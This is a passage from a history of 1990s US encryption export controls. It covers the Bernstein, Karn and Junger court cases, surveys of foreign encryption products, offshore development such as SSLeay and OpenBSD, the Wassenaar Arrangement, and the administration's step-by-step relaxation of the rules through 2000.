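Three judges heard the appeal in December 1997 and ruled two to one for Bernstein on 6 May 1999. Fletcher wrote the opinion.

She first had to decide whether Bernstein could challenge the licensing rules as a whole without applying for a licence and being refused. The Supreme Court allows this for rules that give officials wide discretion and are closely connected to expression. In the leading case, the mayor of Lakewood, Ohio, could refuse newspapers permission to put vending boxes on the pavement. The Court does not allow such a challenge to a law requiring building permits, because although a mayor might misuse it against a newspaper that wants a new printing plant, the chance comes up too rarely for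 the law to be an effective means of censorship.

The Commerce rules gave officials nearly unlimited discretion. They could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", with no more specific guidance. The government promised that officials would not discriminate among ideas. Fletcher called that beside the point, because authors will hold back as long as officials have the power to discriminate, even if they never use it. She cited a National Research Council report in which software vendors said they had reason to keep complaints to themselves, because the same officials would decide their next application.

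The connection to expression was harder to establish. Fletcher relied on statements from cryptographers and programmers, including Harold Abelson of MIT, later the first-named author of the 1997 report on key recovery. Abelson pointed out that the definition of a square root does not include a method for finding one. To find the square root of 10, a person can guess 3, divide 10 by 3 to get 3.33, and average the two to get 3.17. Repeating this with 3.17 gives 3.1623, which is correct to four decimal places. Knowledge of this kind consists of steps, and people can write steps more precisely in a programming language than in English. Other cryptographers can run the code and look for weaknesses.

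Fletcher concluded from this that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations. She wrote that requiring mathematicians to get a licence before publishing equations would plainly be a prior restraint, and that Adam Smith's having written *The Wealth of Nations* without equations would not justify the rule.

The government replied that source code, unlike a blueprint, can control a machine without telling the user anything. Fletcher answered that a computer can't run source code until another program has translated it into object code, and that programmers write source code partly for each other to read. She put more weight on the argument that if any direct effect on a machine removed First Amendment protection, the government could require licenses for ordinary speech as soon as computers could obey spoken commands.

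The Commerce rules set a 90-day deadline, but officials could avoid it by referring an application to the President, who had no deadline. Internal appeals had to end only "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the result. The rules therefore lacked the first two *Freedman* safeguards, and Fletcher did not need to decide whether the third applied. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had discussed an exception for publications that would directly and immediately endanger the country. The government did not invoke it, and it would have been hard to apply to four pages of code with the hash function missing.

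Fletcher's holding was narrow. It did not cover all software, since much of it "surely is not" expressive, and she gave no opinion on object code, the form in which companies such as Netscape sold their products. She also left open whether the rules targeted the content of speech. In remarks that were not part of the holding, she added that encryption might give people back some of the privacy they had lost to electronic communication, and that controls on it might therefore affect other constitutional rights.

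The panel's reasoning covered only source code, but the panel upheld Patel's whole declaration, which also covered object code and encryption devices. The government had asked the judges to narrow the declaration, and Fletcher agreed that Patel might have gone too far. But to separate the parts, the judges would have had to rewrite the Commerce rules line by line, which she considered the government's job.

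### The case for treating code as a tool

Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented, accepted that Bernstein and other academics used source code to exchange ideas, but he considered them exceptions. He saw source code as a building material for an encryption machine, which a few keystrokes could turn into a working one. He thought most people who received it wanted to keep their messages secret and had no interest in the ideas a programmer might find in it. He concluded that exporting source code was normally conduct rather than speech, and that the rules regulated it as they regulated encryption hardware. Anyone could still publish articles containing source code on paper, and he took this as evidence that the rules were not aimed at ideas.

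Nelson objected to letting Bernstein attack the rules on behalf of everyone. He would have sent the case back for Patel to decide whether the rules were unconstitutional as applied to Bernstein's own academic work. Judge Myron Bright, whose vote gave Fletcher her majority, wrote separately that Nelson's view had some validity and that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

Fletcher complained that nothing in the record supported Nelson's claim about most users. Bernstein had filed extensive expert evidence that people use source code expressively, and the government had filed none in reply. The government had said openly that the NSA wanted encryption software controlled "solely on the basis of what it does", whatever ideas the software contained.

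On this evidence, the majority had the stronger argument, though the record was one-sided. Someone who only wants to encrypt a message will usually download the ready-made program, so people who ask for source code are more likely to read it. But Unix users in the 1990s often compiled source code without reading it, to get a program that would run on their computer. Nobody in the case tried to count either group.

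### How the case ended

The Ninth Circuit panel's May 1999 ruling against the encryption controls in *Bernstein* never took effect. The suspension of Patel's order stayed in place while the government considered an appeal, and on 21 June the government asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. Many people nevertheless remember *Bernstein* as the case that struck down the controls. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' headline, "Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy", was a fair summary of the news at the time, but EFF's summary of the case still stops at the panel's ruling.

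On 30 September 1999 the court agreed to a rehearing before eleven judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, so lawyers could no longer cite it as precedent. The judges planned to hear arguments in March 2000. In January 2000 the Commerce Department changed its rules to let people post publicly available source code online without a licence if they notified the government. On 11 April the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel without deciding it.

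Bernstein also considered the new rules too burdensome, and he filed an amended complaint in January 2002. According to his site, cr.yp.to, the government "backed away from its regulations" at a hearing that October, and Patel then dismissed the case as unripe, meaning that the dispute was still hypothetical. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse instead dates the ruling to July 2003 and gives the reason as lack of standing, meaning that Bernstein could not show that the rules harmed him. In either account, Patel did not decide whether the new rules were constitutional.

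After eleven years, Bernstein had won a series of district court rulings, but they set no binding precedent, and the rules covered by Patel's orders against the government no longer existed. Other judges may still find her reasoning on source code persuasive.

From September 1999 the government faced a second hearing in the lawsuit, this one before eleven judges. It had lost every round so far on the constitutional question, and another defeat would have bound every federal trial court in California, where much of the software industry was. That gave the government good reason to change the rules before the hearing, though software companies and their allies in Congress were pressing for the same change.

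### Karn's book and diskette

Philip Karn, an engineer, tested the distinction between paper and disks. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether it controlled the export of Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, a book that included printed source code for several ciphers. The department answered within three weeks that it did not control the book's export, but that this answer did not apply to the disks Schneier offered separately. A week later Karn asked about a diskette containing the same source code as the book, and the department classified it as a defense article.

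Karn appealed twice within the State Department, which issued its final refusal in June 1995. He then sued in Washington. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Charles Richey (1996) dismissed his claim that the distinction was arbitrary, because Congress had barred courts from reviewing the list. Richey reasoned that if exporters could challenge each ruling on a product, every disappointed exporter would sue. He considered the dispute a policy question for the President and Congress and complained that Karn had needlessly brought it to court.

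The bar on review did not cover Karn's constitutional claims, but Richey rejected those too. He was willing to assume that the First Amendment protected source code, but held that the government was controlling the diskette because a file that a computer can read makes encryption easier for foreign targets, not because of any idea in it. He therefore applied a lenient test for rules that restrict speech only incidentally, and the government passed it. Government lawyers conceded that people could also encrypt with printed code, but said that the diskette was much easier to use.

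That was true in 1994, and typing in many pages of code by hand is error-prone. But the saving was small for anyone determined to get the program, as the volunteers who scanned PGP later showed, and an intelligence service could certainly have had the code typed in. The Commerce Department later reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, so even its exemption for books was uncertain.

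Richey ruled on 22 March 1996, less than a month before Patel held that source code was speech. The two judges differed mainly over licensing. Richey accepted the rule because of its purpose, while Patel later rejected a similar defence because the purpose did not limit what officials could do. The appeals court in Washington never settled the matter, because it sent Karn's case back to the lower court in early 1997, after control of encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department.

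### Junger's website

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for the course. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export a chapter of his textbook without a licence, even though it contained source code, but that he needed a licence to export the programs in electronic form.

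Junger lost in the district court in 1998. Judge James Gwin, whom Nelson later quoted in his dissent, wrote that exporters of encryption source code nearly always want "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas". He compared the software to dedicated encryption hardware.

The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed Gwin's decision on 4 April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. The court said that code's practical function does not remove this protection, but that judges should consider it when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating.

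The court did not decide whether the export rules were constitutional. The Commerce Department had changed them three months earlier, so the judges sent the case back for Gwin to consider whether Junger could still challenge them. *Junger v. Daley* is less famous than *Bernstein*, but it remained in force, so federal trial judges in Ohio have to accept that source code is protected speech. Those in California may consider the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion but don't have to follow it.

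### The test for code that speaks and functions

Richey and the Sixth Circuit used the same test, which comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card in protest against the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. A rule that restricts speech only as a side effect is valid under this test if it meets four conditions:

1. The government has the power to make the rule.
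2. The rule furthers an important or substantial government interest.
3. That interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression.
4. The rule restricts speech no more than the interest requires.

Lawyers call this intermediate scrutiny. It is much easier for the government to satisfy than the test for rules that target an idea, and easier than the nearly absolute rule against prior restraints.

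Other courts have since followed the same approach. Film studios sued Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, for posting DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVDs, on the web. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York agreed that the program was speech but found that the law against such tools targeted what the program did, not the information it conveyed to programmers. The court upheld an order barring Corley from posting DeCSS or linking to copies elsewhere. A developer that claimed its model weights were speech would probably face the same test.

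In 2015 a federal judge in Texas applied intermediate scrutiny to ITAR itself. The State Department had told a company called Defense Distributed to take down its files for 3D-printing guns while officials decided whether it needed a licence. The judge refused to suspend the rules because he thought they would probably pass intermediate scrutiny. An appeals court upheld his refusal the next year without deciding the speech question.

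The test covers a rule's purpose and effects, but not directly whether officials face a deadline or judicial review. Fletcher's objection to the encryption rules would have applied even if they had met all four conditions, because she treated unlimited discretion as a defect in itself. Because the Ninth Circuit withdrew her opinion, no appellate precedent settles how that objection applies to export licences for software.

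The encryption controls might also have had trouble with the test. The Sixth Circuit said that the government had to show that the harm to national security was real and that its rule would reduce it, not simply assert a danger. The exemption for printed code helped the government on the fourth condition, because cryptographers could still publish on paper, but hurt it on the second, because a reader in another country could have typed in the four pages of Snuffle in an evening. No appeals court weighed these points, because in all three cases the government changed the rules first.

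## Strong encryption written outside the United States

The export rules applied to Americans and to products made in the United States. They could not stop an Australian who read a published description of a cipher from writing his own version. Throughout the 1990s the software industry argued that foreigners were doing this on a large scale and tried to prove it by counting their products.

### Counting foreign products

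In May 1993 the Software Publishers Association commissioned a worldwide survey of encryption products from Trusted Information Systems (TIS), a security company. Its founder, Stephen Walker, had spent 22 years at the Defense Department, some of them at the NSA. That October, he told a House subcommittee that a few people working part-time had found 264 foreign products from manufacturers in 21 countries. They had literature or software for 200 of the products, 123 of which used DES, and were still confirming the other 64 (Walker 1993, *Oral Testimony by Stephen T. Walker*).

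TIS also ordered DES programs from companies in Israel, Britain, Denmark and Germany, and received all of them within days. At the hearing, Walker's staff sent a tape recording from one workstation to another, encrypting it first with a DES program from Australia and then with one from Sweden. Both programs gave the same result because DES is a published standard. Walker inferred that foreign companies could ship DES programs almost anywhere. Most of his purchases showed only that they could ship to the United States, though a distributor in Bahrain also sold one of the British programs.

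TIS continued the survey until December 1997. In 1999 a team at George Washington University updated it with the company's former research division, which by then belonged to Network Associates. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) describe how they posted a questionnaire to newsgroups and mailing lists and went through trade magazines and buyers' guides. They found most of the new products by searching the web, and the whole search took three weeks.

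| Date | Foreign products | Countries with manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| October 1993 | 264, including 64 unconfirmed | 21 |
| December 1997 | 656 | 29 |
| May 1999 | 805 | 35 |

At least 167 of the 805 products used a cipher stronger than DES, such as the Swiss cipher IDEA or Triple DES, which applies DES three times. Many of the others used ordinary DES, which the EFF's machine had broken the year before. Of the 805 products, 139 came from Britain and 104 from Germany.

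These totals are a poor guide to how fast foreign encryption was growing, since a longer search turns up more products. Mexico went from one product to six because the team came across a single company. The totals also don't show how many people used each product. The Intercept's *New Survey Suggests U.S. Encryption Ban Would Just Send Market Overseas* (2016) reported that a similar survey that year found only 546 foreign products, although far more people used encryption by then. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, partly funded the 1999 survey.

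### The government's reply

The Commerce Department and the NSA had finished their own study of the foreign market in July 1995 and released a censored version the following January. David Banisar of EPIC, which had sued for the full text, circulated the executive summary. According to *Commerce Report on Crypto Availability* (Banisar, 1996), the NSA had obtained 28 programs from 22 producers in 10 countries. The producers claimed that 21 of the programs used DES. The press release said that some were less secure than advertised, but the paragraph of the summary that should contain the test results is blank.

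The claim is plausible, because a program can run DES correctly and still choose its keys badly, as Netscape's browser did. But the government published no evidence that foreign programmers made such mistakes more often than Americans. Hoffman and colleagues worked from samples that the TIS researchers had bought or downloaded over the years and found foreign and American products comparable on average, but they published no test results either. Wolfe (1998) disputed the government's view in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, and pointed out that readers could not see the government's analysis.

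The government had better evidence about the market. American companies made about 75 percent of the general-purpose software on sale abroad, such as word processors and databases. All the general-purpose programs with encryption that the study found were American. Foreign companies competed in specialised security products, which customers usually bought directly from the manufacturer. Sources in 14 of the 31 countries surveyed said export controls limited American market share, while sources in seven others saw little or no effect.

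In 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department's licensing office, called claims of widespread foreign availability inaccurate and said that American encryption was superior on the whole. These claims appeared in *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, part of an annual report on export controls, which also cited the TIS count of 656 foreign products. The bureau conceded that few customers, if any, examined the quality of the encryption before buying, and that most went by price, features and advertised strength. An American company with a well-made 40-bit product could therefore lose a sale to a badly made one advertised as 128-bit.

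The availability of foreign encryption did not legally oblige the government to relax its controls. When President Clinton moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department in November 1996, he suspended the department's foreign-availability rules for encryption. He stated in the order that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that officials could not discuss the question publicly without revealing classified information. The department could still consider foreign products if it wished.

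The two sides largely measured different things. The surveys showed that foreigners who wanted strong encryption could buy it, while the government's study showed that most people used American software with whatever encryption it included. Foreign programmers threatened the controls more seriously when they began adding strong encryption to American software.

### SSLeay and the Apache web server

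Netscape had published the specification for SSL, so a programmer anywhere could write software that communicated with its browsers. Eric Young, who had helped break the first Netscape challenge while working from Australia, wrote a free library of SSL routines called SSLeay, after his initials. Young said in his August 1995 announcement that he had written all the code from public material, nearly all of it outside working hours. He offered the library from a server at the University of Queensland. His colleague Tim Hudson had prompted him to start it, according to the *SSLeay and SSLapps FAQ* (1998), and added SSL to existing programs for web browsing, file transfer and remote login.

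Australia and Britain also had export controls on encryption, but the *SSLeay Legality FAQ* (1996) says that both enforced them less strictly than the United States did. RSA's American patent did not stop Young either.

SSLeay made it possible to build a secure web server without exporting any encryption from the United States. Apache, a free web server, became the most widely used in the world. Its developers shared the source code but left encryption out of the standard version. Ben Laurie in Britain wrote a set of changes called Apache-SSL, and Ralf Engelschall in Germany later wrote another, mod_ssl. A company in Oslo could then proceed as follows:

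1. Download Apache's source code, which contained nothing that the encryption rules covered.
2. Add Laurie's or Engelschall's changes from a European server.
3. Download SSLeay from Australia.
4. Compile the three into one program, a web server with 128-bit encryption.

Diffie and Landau consider this kind of assembly one of the reasons the controls became unworkable. Foreigners could add encryption to a program much more easily if they had its source code. The Bureau of Export Administration eventually acknowledged the problem in its *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, which said that controls were easier to enforce on proprietary encryption than on "open source" encryption.

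Americans could import the same software, but they normally had to pay for a patent licence, according to Apache Week, a newsletter for Apache users. C2Net, a Californian company, paid RSA for a licence and sold a packaged version of Apache called Stronghold. Its programmers worked in Europe and Australia, so it could sell strong encryption worldwide. According to Inf's Lair (2017), a programmer's blog, no other commercial web server could match this.

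Young and Hudson left C2Net in 1998, and others continued their library under the name OpenSSL. Its first release was on 23 December 1998 (OpenSSL, 2018).

These servers could not protect a foreign customer by themselves, because they still had to fall back to 40-bit encryption for Netscape's international browser. SSLeay and OpenSSL therefore included the weak export modes, even though the library was written abroad to escape American rules. The FREAK attack later exploited those modes.

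### Adding strong encryption to weak browsers

Programmers abroad found several ways to strengthen encryption in the browser. Fortify, a free program by Farrell McKay in Australia, altered the copy of Netscape's international browser on the user's disk and unlocked its built-in 128-bit encryption for every website.

C2Net's SafePassage ran on the customer's computer and did not modify the browser. The browser made a 40-bit connection to SafePassage, which then made a 128-bit connection to the website, so no weakly encrypted data left the machine.

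Fortify and SafePassage helped only people who knew about the problem and installed them. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, supplied the extra encryption through banks instead. Its software ran Java programs in the browser to encrypt data with a 128-bit key. Brokat said that a weak American browser could be "topped up" for a session. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a similar product called WebSecure.

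In September 1998 a committee of outside advisers to the Commerce Department, whose findings Hoffman and colleagues reprinted, described the software company Brokat as a warning. The committee said Brokat had won half the European market for internet banking by offering stronger encryption than banks could get from Netscape or Microsoft. Encryption brought in no more than 10 percent of Brokat's revenue, because banks that came for it also bought other software. The advisers thought that counting foreign products missed this danger. They gave no source for the market share, and by then Netscape and Microsoft could also offer approved banks 128-bit connections, though Brokat had already signed up its customers.

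Other companies used the American rules in their advertising. Cybernetica, in Estonia, promised that there were "no 'political' restrictions on key lengths". Utimaco, a German company, guaranteed that its security did not require anyone to deposit keys with a government. The advisers complained that foreign governments and security companies often told customers that all American encryption had a back door. That claim was false, but Washington's campaign for key recovery made it easy to believe.

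### OpenBSD

Theo de Raadt, a programmer in Calgary, started the free operating system OpenBSD in 1995. He and his colleagues wanted encryption throughout the system, from stored passwords to network connections.

Canada was a suitable place to develop encryption for export because its rules let people export freely available software that did not originate in the United States. Under an agreement with Washington, Canadians could import American encryption without a licence but could not freely re-export it. OpenBSD therefore had volunteers outside the United States write its encryption code and built its releases outside the US, while Americans worked on other parts of the system.

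In December 1999 the OpenBSD project released OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to distant computers over an encrypted connection. It was based on an early free version of SSH, which the Finnish programmer Tatu Ylönen wrote. OpenSSH became the standard tool for this job, including on servers in the United States.

In 1997 NIST asked for a cipher to replace DES, the US government's encryption standard, and people outside the United States submitted 10 of the 15 candidates. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, a cipher designed by two Belgians, for the Advanced Encryption Standard.

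### American companies move the work abroad

American companies could also hire foreigners to write their software. TIS wrote an email program for the PEM standard and hoped to sell it to the British government. After the 1992 agreement it offered a 40-bit version, which the British declined because they could already get DES at home. Walker then hired British scientists to write the program again from the published specifications, using British versions of DES. He expected that he could import the result, and TIS might then no longer need its American team.

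RSA Data Security, whose ciphers had been the basis of the 40-bit agreement, opened an Australian office centred on Young and Hudson in January 1999. A Wired report excerpted in Linux Today's *Down Under and Out of Reach* said the company wanted to hire the two men and to bypass the export restrictions. Hoffman and colleagues list PGP's company and Sun Microsystems among the other firms that bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad.

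This approach was legally awkward because the Commerce Department's rules forbade Americans from knowingly helping foreigners develop controlled encryption without a licence, including by training them. An American parent company therefore had to make sure that its own engineers did not train its foreign programmers. The department's advisers also described partnerships in which an American company supplied an application and a foreign one added the encryption. They called these arrangements "highly risky under U.S. law", though not illegal in themselves, and expected more companies to try them.

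Walker told Congress that AT&T sold security devices made in a Swiss factory to customers in the United States. If one broke, its owner could not lawfully send it back to Switzerland for repair.

The advisers concluded that American policy had fostered encryption skills in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel. Hoffman and colleagues thought those skills were already widespread. Both can be true, because people abroad learned from published research and the controls gave them customers. A count of products can't separate the effect of the controls from that of the internet, which was increasing demand for encryption everywhere.

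### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The controls would have worked much better if other countries had imposed the same ones. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through CoCom, a committee that restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom dissolved in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later and included Russia and other former enemies. Its 33 members agreed on lists of goods to control, but each decided for itself how to apply them.

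Both systems had a General Software Note, which exempted programs on general sale to the public and software "in the public domain", meaning software that anyone was free to pass on. A German company could therefore sell a 128-bit program in shops abroad without a licence if the German government followed the note. The United States had never applied the exemption to encryption.

President Clinton appointed David Aaron as special envoy to persuade other governments to adopt a common policy, and the administration hoped they would also support key recovery. After the OECD issued its guidelines in 1997, the Bureau of Export Administration said they allowed for a global system of key management. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by a coalition of civil liberties groups, read the same guidelines as an argument for relaxing controls and leaving encryption to the market. The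 guidelines' cautious wording on access to keys allowed both readings.

Aaron had more success at Wassenaar. In December 1998 the members agreed to the following changes:

| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any encryption up to 56 bits | Controlled, unless exempt | Free |
| Mass-market software up to 64 bits | Free | Free |
| Mass-market software above 64 bits | Free | Controlled |
| Mass-market hardware up to 64 bits | Controlled | Free |
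| Software in the public domain | Free | Free |

The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) described the change to mass-market software as closing a loophole. Diffie and Landau call the agreement a coup for the Clinton administration, which expected that countries with few or no restrictions would now impose them.

The public-domain exemption left a large gap in the controls. A company that sold a 128-bit program in shops now needed a licence under the agreed rules, but volunteers could give away software with the same cipher without one. SSLeay, OpenSSL and OpenBSD all qualified for the exemption. A foreigner who could not buy the commercial program could therefore still get strong encryption for free. The United States still required a licence to post encryption source code online, so American programmers had less freedom than the agreement allowed.

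The United States was late even in allowing 56-bit exports. The Commerce Department's advisers had noted that Canada, and apparently Britain, had already lifted export controls on 56-bit DES, and that by 1996 Germany had approved its export to almost every country. A German company often waited two or three months for a licence to export a new product, while the State Department took under a week on average for routine applications in 1995. But the German company could be sure of getting the licence and did not have to include key recovery, so it could promise delivery before the licence arrived.

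### Germany and France

Six months after the agreement, in June 1999, the German cabinet adopted a policy that let people use encryption of any strength and rejected compulsory key escrow. The cabinet also promised to support German encryption companies. The economics ministry later helped pay for work on GnuPG, the free successor to PGP, including a version for Windows.

France had traditionally controlled domestic use of encryption more strictly than the United States did. It restricted private use of strong encryption and had planned for approved third parties to hold users' keys. In January 1999, a few weeks after the Wassenaar agreement, Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that the government would abandon this system, and decrees in March allowed people to use keys of up to 128 bits without permission. The United States thus lost its most important European example of compulsory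 escrow.

Diffie and Landau attribute much of the European change to Echelon, a surveillance network run by the United States, Britain and their English-speaking allies. According to a report for the European Parliament, it targeted commercial communications, and James Woolsey, a former CIA director, acknowledged that economic espionage was part of its purpose. Governments as different as Denmark's, which had no controls, and France's now agreed that they needed encryption to protect themselves from American intelligence. Germany also had an industry that sold encryption, which gave it a commercial reason to support exports. In June 2000 the European Union's ministers announced that they would end controls on encryption exports among its members and to close partners, including the United States.

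## The retreat from 1996 to 2000

While David Aaron was asking other governments to restrict encryption, the Clinton administration was loosening its own rules. Congress debated several bills that would have forced the administration to do so but enacted none of them, so the administration set the terms of each change itself.

### Commercial encryption leaves the Munitions List

On 15 November 1996, President Clinton signed *Memorandum on Encryption Export Policy* (Clinton, 1996), which moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to Commerce Department control. It cited encryption's widespread civilian use and the market's importance to the American economy. Products designed or adapted for military use stayed with the State Department. Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), signed the same day, set the conditions of the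 move.

Besides suspending the foreign-availability rules for encryption, Clinton excluded it from the Commerce Department's usual exemption for foreign products with only a small American component. A foreign company that built American encryption into its own program could therefore need US permission to sell that program in a third country. The Justice Department, which oversees the FBI, gained a vote on licences.

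The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department's licensing office, put the order into effect on 30 December. Its notice, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), stated that the rule involved "no new curtailment of exports" because it maintained "a continuity of controls". The wording served a legal purpose, but it also fairly described what most exporters experienced.

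In his memorandum, Clinton also warned that encryption products would go back on the Munitions List if Congress passed a new export control statute that did not allow adequate controls on them. The statute behind the Commerce Department's controls had expired, and he was keeping the controls in place under emergency powers.

### Two years to build key recovery

The December rule kept the quick review for 40-bit mass-market software. It also let companies export encryption of any key length if the product included key recovery and the department had approved the agent who would hold the keys. These exports could go anywhere except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

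A company without a key recovery product could export 56-bit encryption until 31 December 1998, but it had to submit a plan for building or marketing one. Officials judged the plan by the scale of the company's research and marketing and by how soon it would name a recovery agent. Every six months they checked its progress against agreed milestones before renewing the permission. After that date, the company could apply for licences to sell more 56-bit copies to existing customers, but only in proportion to what those customers already had.

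Banks soon got better terms. In May 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Commerce Department announced that it would approve products of any key length designed for financial transactions after a single review. For two years, it would also approve strong general-purpose products for transactions between banks, if the manufacturer agreed to develop a recoverable version.

The wider plan for key recovery was going badly. In early 1998 Commerce Secretary William Daley said that the policy was right but its implementation was a failure, according to *Encryption Technology*, the Congressional Research Service's 2001 history of the debate.

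### Exceptions by industry

On 16 September 1998 Vice President Al Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products without promising key recovery. The EFF's machine had broken a 56-bit message two months earlier. The administration also allowed exports of stronger encryption to particular kinds of customer under a licence exception, which lets a company export without applying for each sale. Each product still had to pass one technical review first.

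The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) set out the terms, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) put them into effect on 31 December.

| Customer | Key length | Destinations | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any user | 56 bits | All but the seven excluded countries | Chips and programmers' toolkits still needed a licence |
| Subsidiaries of American companies | Any | All but the seven | Internal company use |
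| Insurance companies | Any | The 45 countries already approved for banks | Branches elsewhere also qualified, except in the seven |
| Health and medical organisations | Any | The same 45 | No foreign drug manufacturers or military hospitals |
| Online merchants | Any | The same 45 | Buying and selling only; no arms manufacturers |

Some export permissions covered only specific uses. An airline could take a ticket order over a 128-bit connection, but it could not use the same permission to encrypt its staff's ordinary email. The White House said the new terms opened almost 70 percent of the world's economy to American encryption.

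Other commercial firms in most major markets could buy "recoverable" products with keys of any length under more flexible licences. These products gave someone other than the user access to the unencrypted text without storing a spare key. That July a group of software companies had proposed a "private doorbell", which would capture data for the police before it was encrypted and sent over the internet. Industry groups welcomed the September policy but complained that 56 bits were no longer enough and that the detailed rules might undo much of the benefit.

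### The SAFE bill

Representative Bob Goodlatte of Virginia tried to relax the controls by law. His Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act went through five House committees in 1997, and two of them, National Security and Intelligence, rewrote it to keep or tighten the controls. FBI Director Louis Freeh told a Senate subcommittee that September that he wanted key recovery built into products sold inside the United States. Gore said Freeh was giving the FBI's view and the administration's policy had not changed. The House Rules Committee never sent the bill to a vote.

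Goodlatte introduced a new version, H.R. 850, on 25 February 1999 with 204 co-sponsors. It later had 258, a majority of the House, including most of the leaders of both parties. The bill would have given the Commerce Secretary sole authority over non-military encryption. Companies could have exported many kinds of encryption without a licence after a 15-day review to check that the product worked as its maker described.

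The bill would have required the Secretary to allow exports of strong encryption if comparable products were on sale abroad, restoring the test that Clinton had suspended. The Secretary could have blocked a sale to a particular foreign buyer only on substantial evidence that the product was destined for military or terrorist use. The bill would also have prohibited the government from requiring key escrow.

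The same thing happened as in 1997, and by late July five committees had reported five versions.

| Committee | Date in 1999 | Effect on exports |
|---|---|---|
| Judiciary | 27 April | Did not address the export provisions |
| Commerce | 2 July | Kept the relaxation; doubled the review to 30 working days; allowed refusals on national security grounds |
| International Relations | 19 July | Kept the relaxation; lowered the evidence needed for a refusal from "substantial" to "credible" |
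| Armed Services | 21 July | Replaced the bill; let the President refuse any export on national security grounds, with no review by courts |
| Intelligence | 23 July | Replaced the bill; required a licence above 64 bits unless the President made an exception |

The Armed Services and Intelligence versions would have written into law the kind of presidential discretion that Goodlatte wanted to remove. The Rules Committee had not yet chosen which version would reach the House floor when the administration acted.

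In 1997 Senator John McCain had sponsored a bill much closer to the administration's position. In April 1999 he introduced the PROTECT Act (S. 798), which would have immediately freed exports of encryption with keys of up to 64 bits. Companies could have exported stronger products to a list of approved customers and, from 2002 at the latest, anything that used the new federal cipher standard. His committee approved the bill in June, but the full Senate never voted on it. The Defense and Justice Departments opposed both McCain's bill and Goodlatte's.

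### The announcement of September 1999

On 16 September 1999 the administration went further on key length than McCain had proposed. Companies would be able to export encryption of any strength to non-government users everywhere except the seven countries, after one technical review. They would also be able to export retail products to foreign governments. Exporters would have to report where they sent products with keys longer than 64 bits, and the government could still refuse sales of other products to foreign governments and armies. The administration also dropped the licence requirement for foreign nationals who worked on encryption for American firms inside the United States.

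Officials disagreed about how to describe the 1999 changes to export controls. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told reporters that the new policy was "not a relaxation", according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999). Attorney General Janet Reno had just said that it "substantially relaxes export controls". She also acknowledged that, as a result, "more terrorists and criminals will use encryption".

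To compensate for loosening export controls, the administration sent Congress a bill called the Cyberspace Electronic Security Act. It would have provided $80 million over four years for an FBI centre to help police deal with encrypted evidence, and allowed prosecutors to keep their decryption methods secret in court. It would also have protected keys left with recovery agents, without requiring anyone to use one. No member introduced the bill in that Congress.

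### The rules of 2000

The Commerce Department issued draft rules late in 1999, and companies and privacy groups objected to them. The final version appeared on 14 January 2000, a month late, and was less restrictive in several respects.

Companies could ship to non-government customers 30 days after submitting a product for review. The Commerce Department counted a product as retail if it was generally available to the public, easy to install, and hard for the customer to modify. The final rules extended this definition to products sold by mail order, by telephone or online. Mass-market products of up to 64 bits no longer needed a review. High-end routers and switches did not count as retail, so selling them to foreign governments still required a licence.

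Programmers could now post encryption source code online without a review, a provision missing from the draft. The code had to be publicly available, and its author could not charge a royalty on products that others built with it. Whoever posted it had to notify the department and supply the web address or a copy. In February the department reportedly told Bernstein in writing that he could post his cipher.

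The new rules reduced the licensing work quickly. The Bureau of Export Administration processed 1,094 licence applications in the fiscal year that ended in September 2000, 37 percent fewer than the year before. It approved 842, worth about $1.9 billion, refused nine, and returned the rest without a decision. Between January and September it also reviewed 1,077 products with keys longer than 64 bits, and 65 percent of them qualified as retail.

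The Commerce Department relaxed the rules again on 19 October 2000. Companies could export nearly all encryption to any customer, including governments, in the 15 countries of the European Union and in Australia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Poland and Switzerland. They only had to notify the department beforehand and did not have to wait 30 days. Only specialised code-breaking tools still needed a licence. The department also stopped requiring reports on browsers, email programs and other desktop software, which removed most of the paperwork for products like Netscape's.

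One company, BMC, told the department that a control on software sold over the internet was unenforceable because a seller could not verify who the buyer was. The department conceded that such transfers were hard to detect but argued that valuable sales left a commercial trail.

### Why the administration gave way

When Gore relaxed the rules in 1998, he also called for a review in a year, and the new policy came out exactly a year later, in September 1999. The review's outcome is harder to explain than its timing, because Reno had warned Congress only that July about criminals using commercial encryption.

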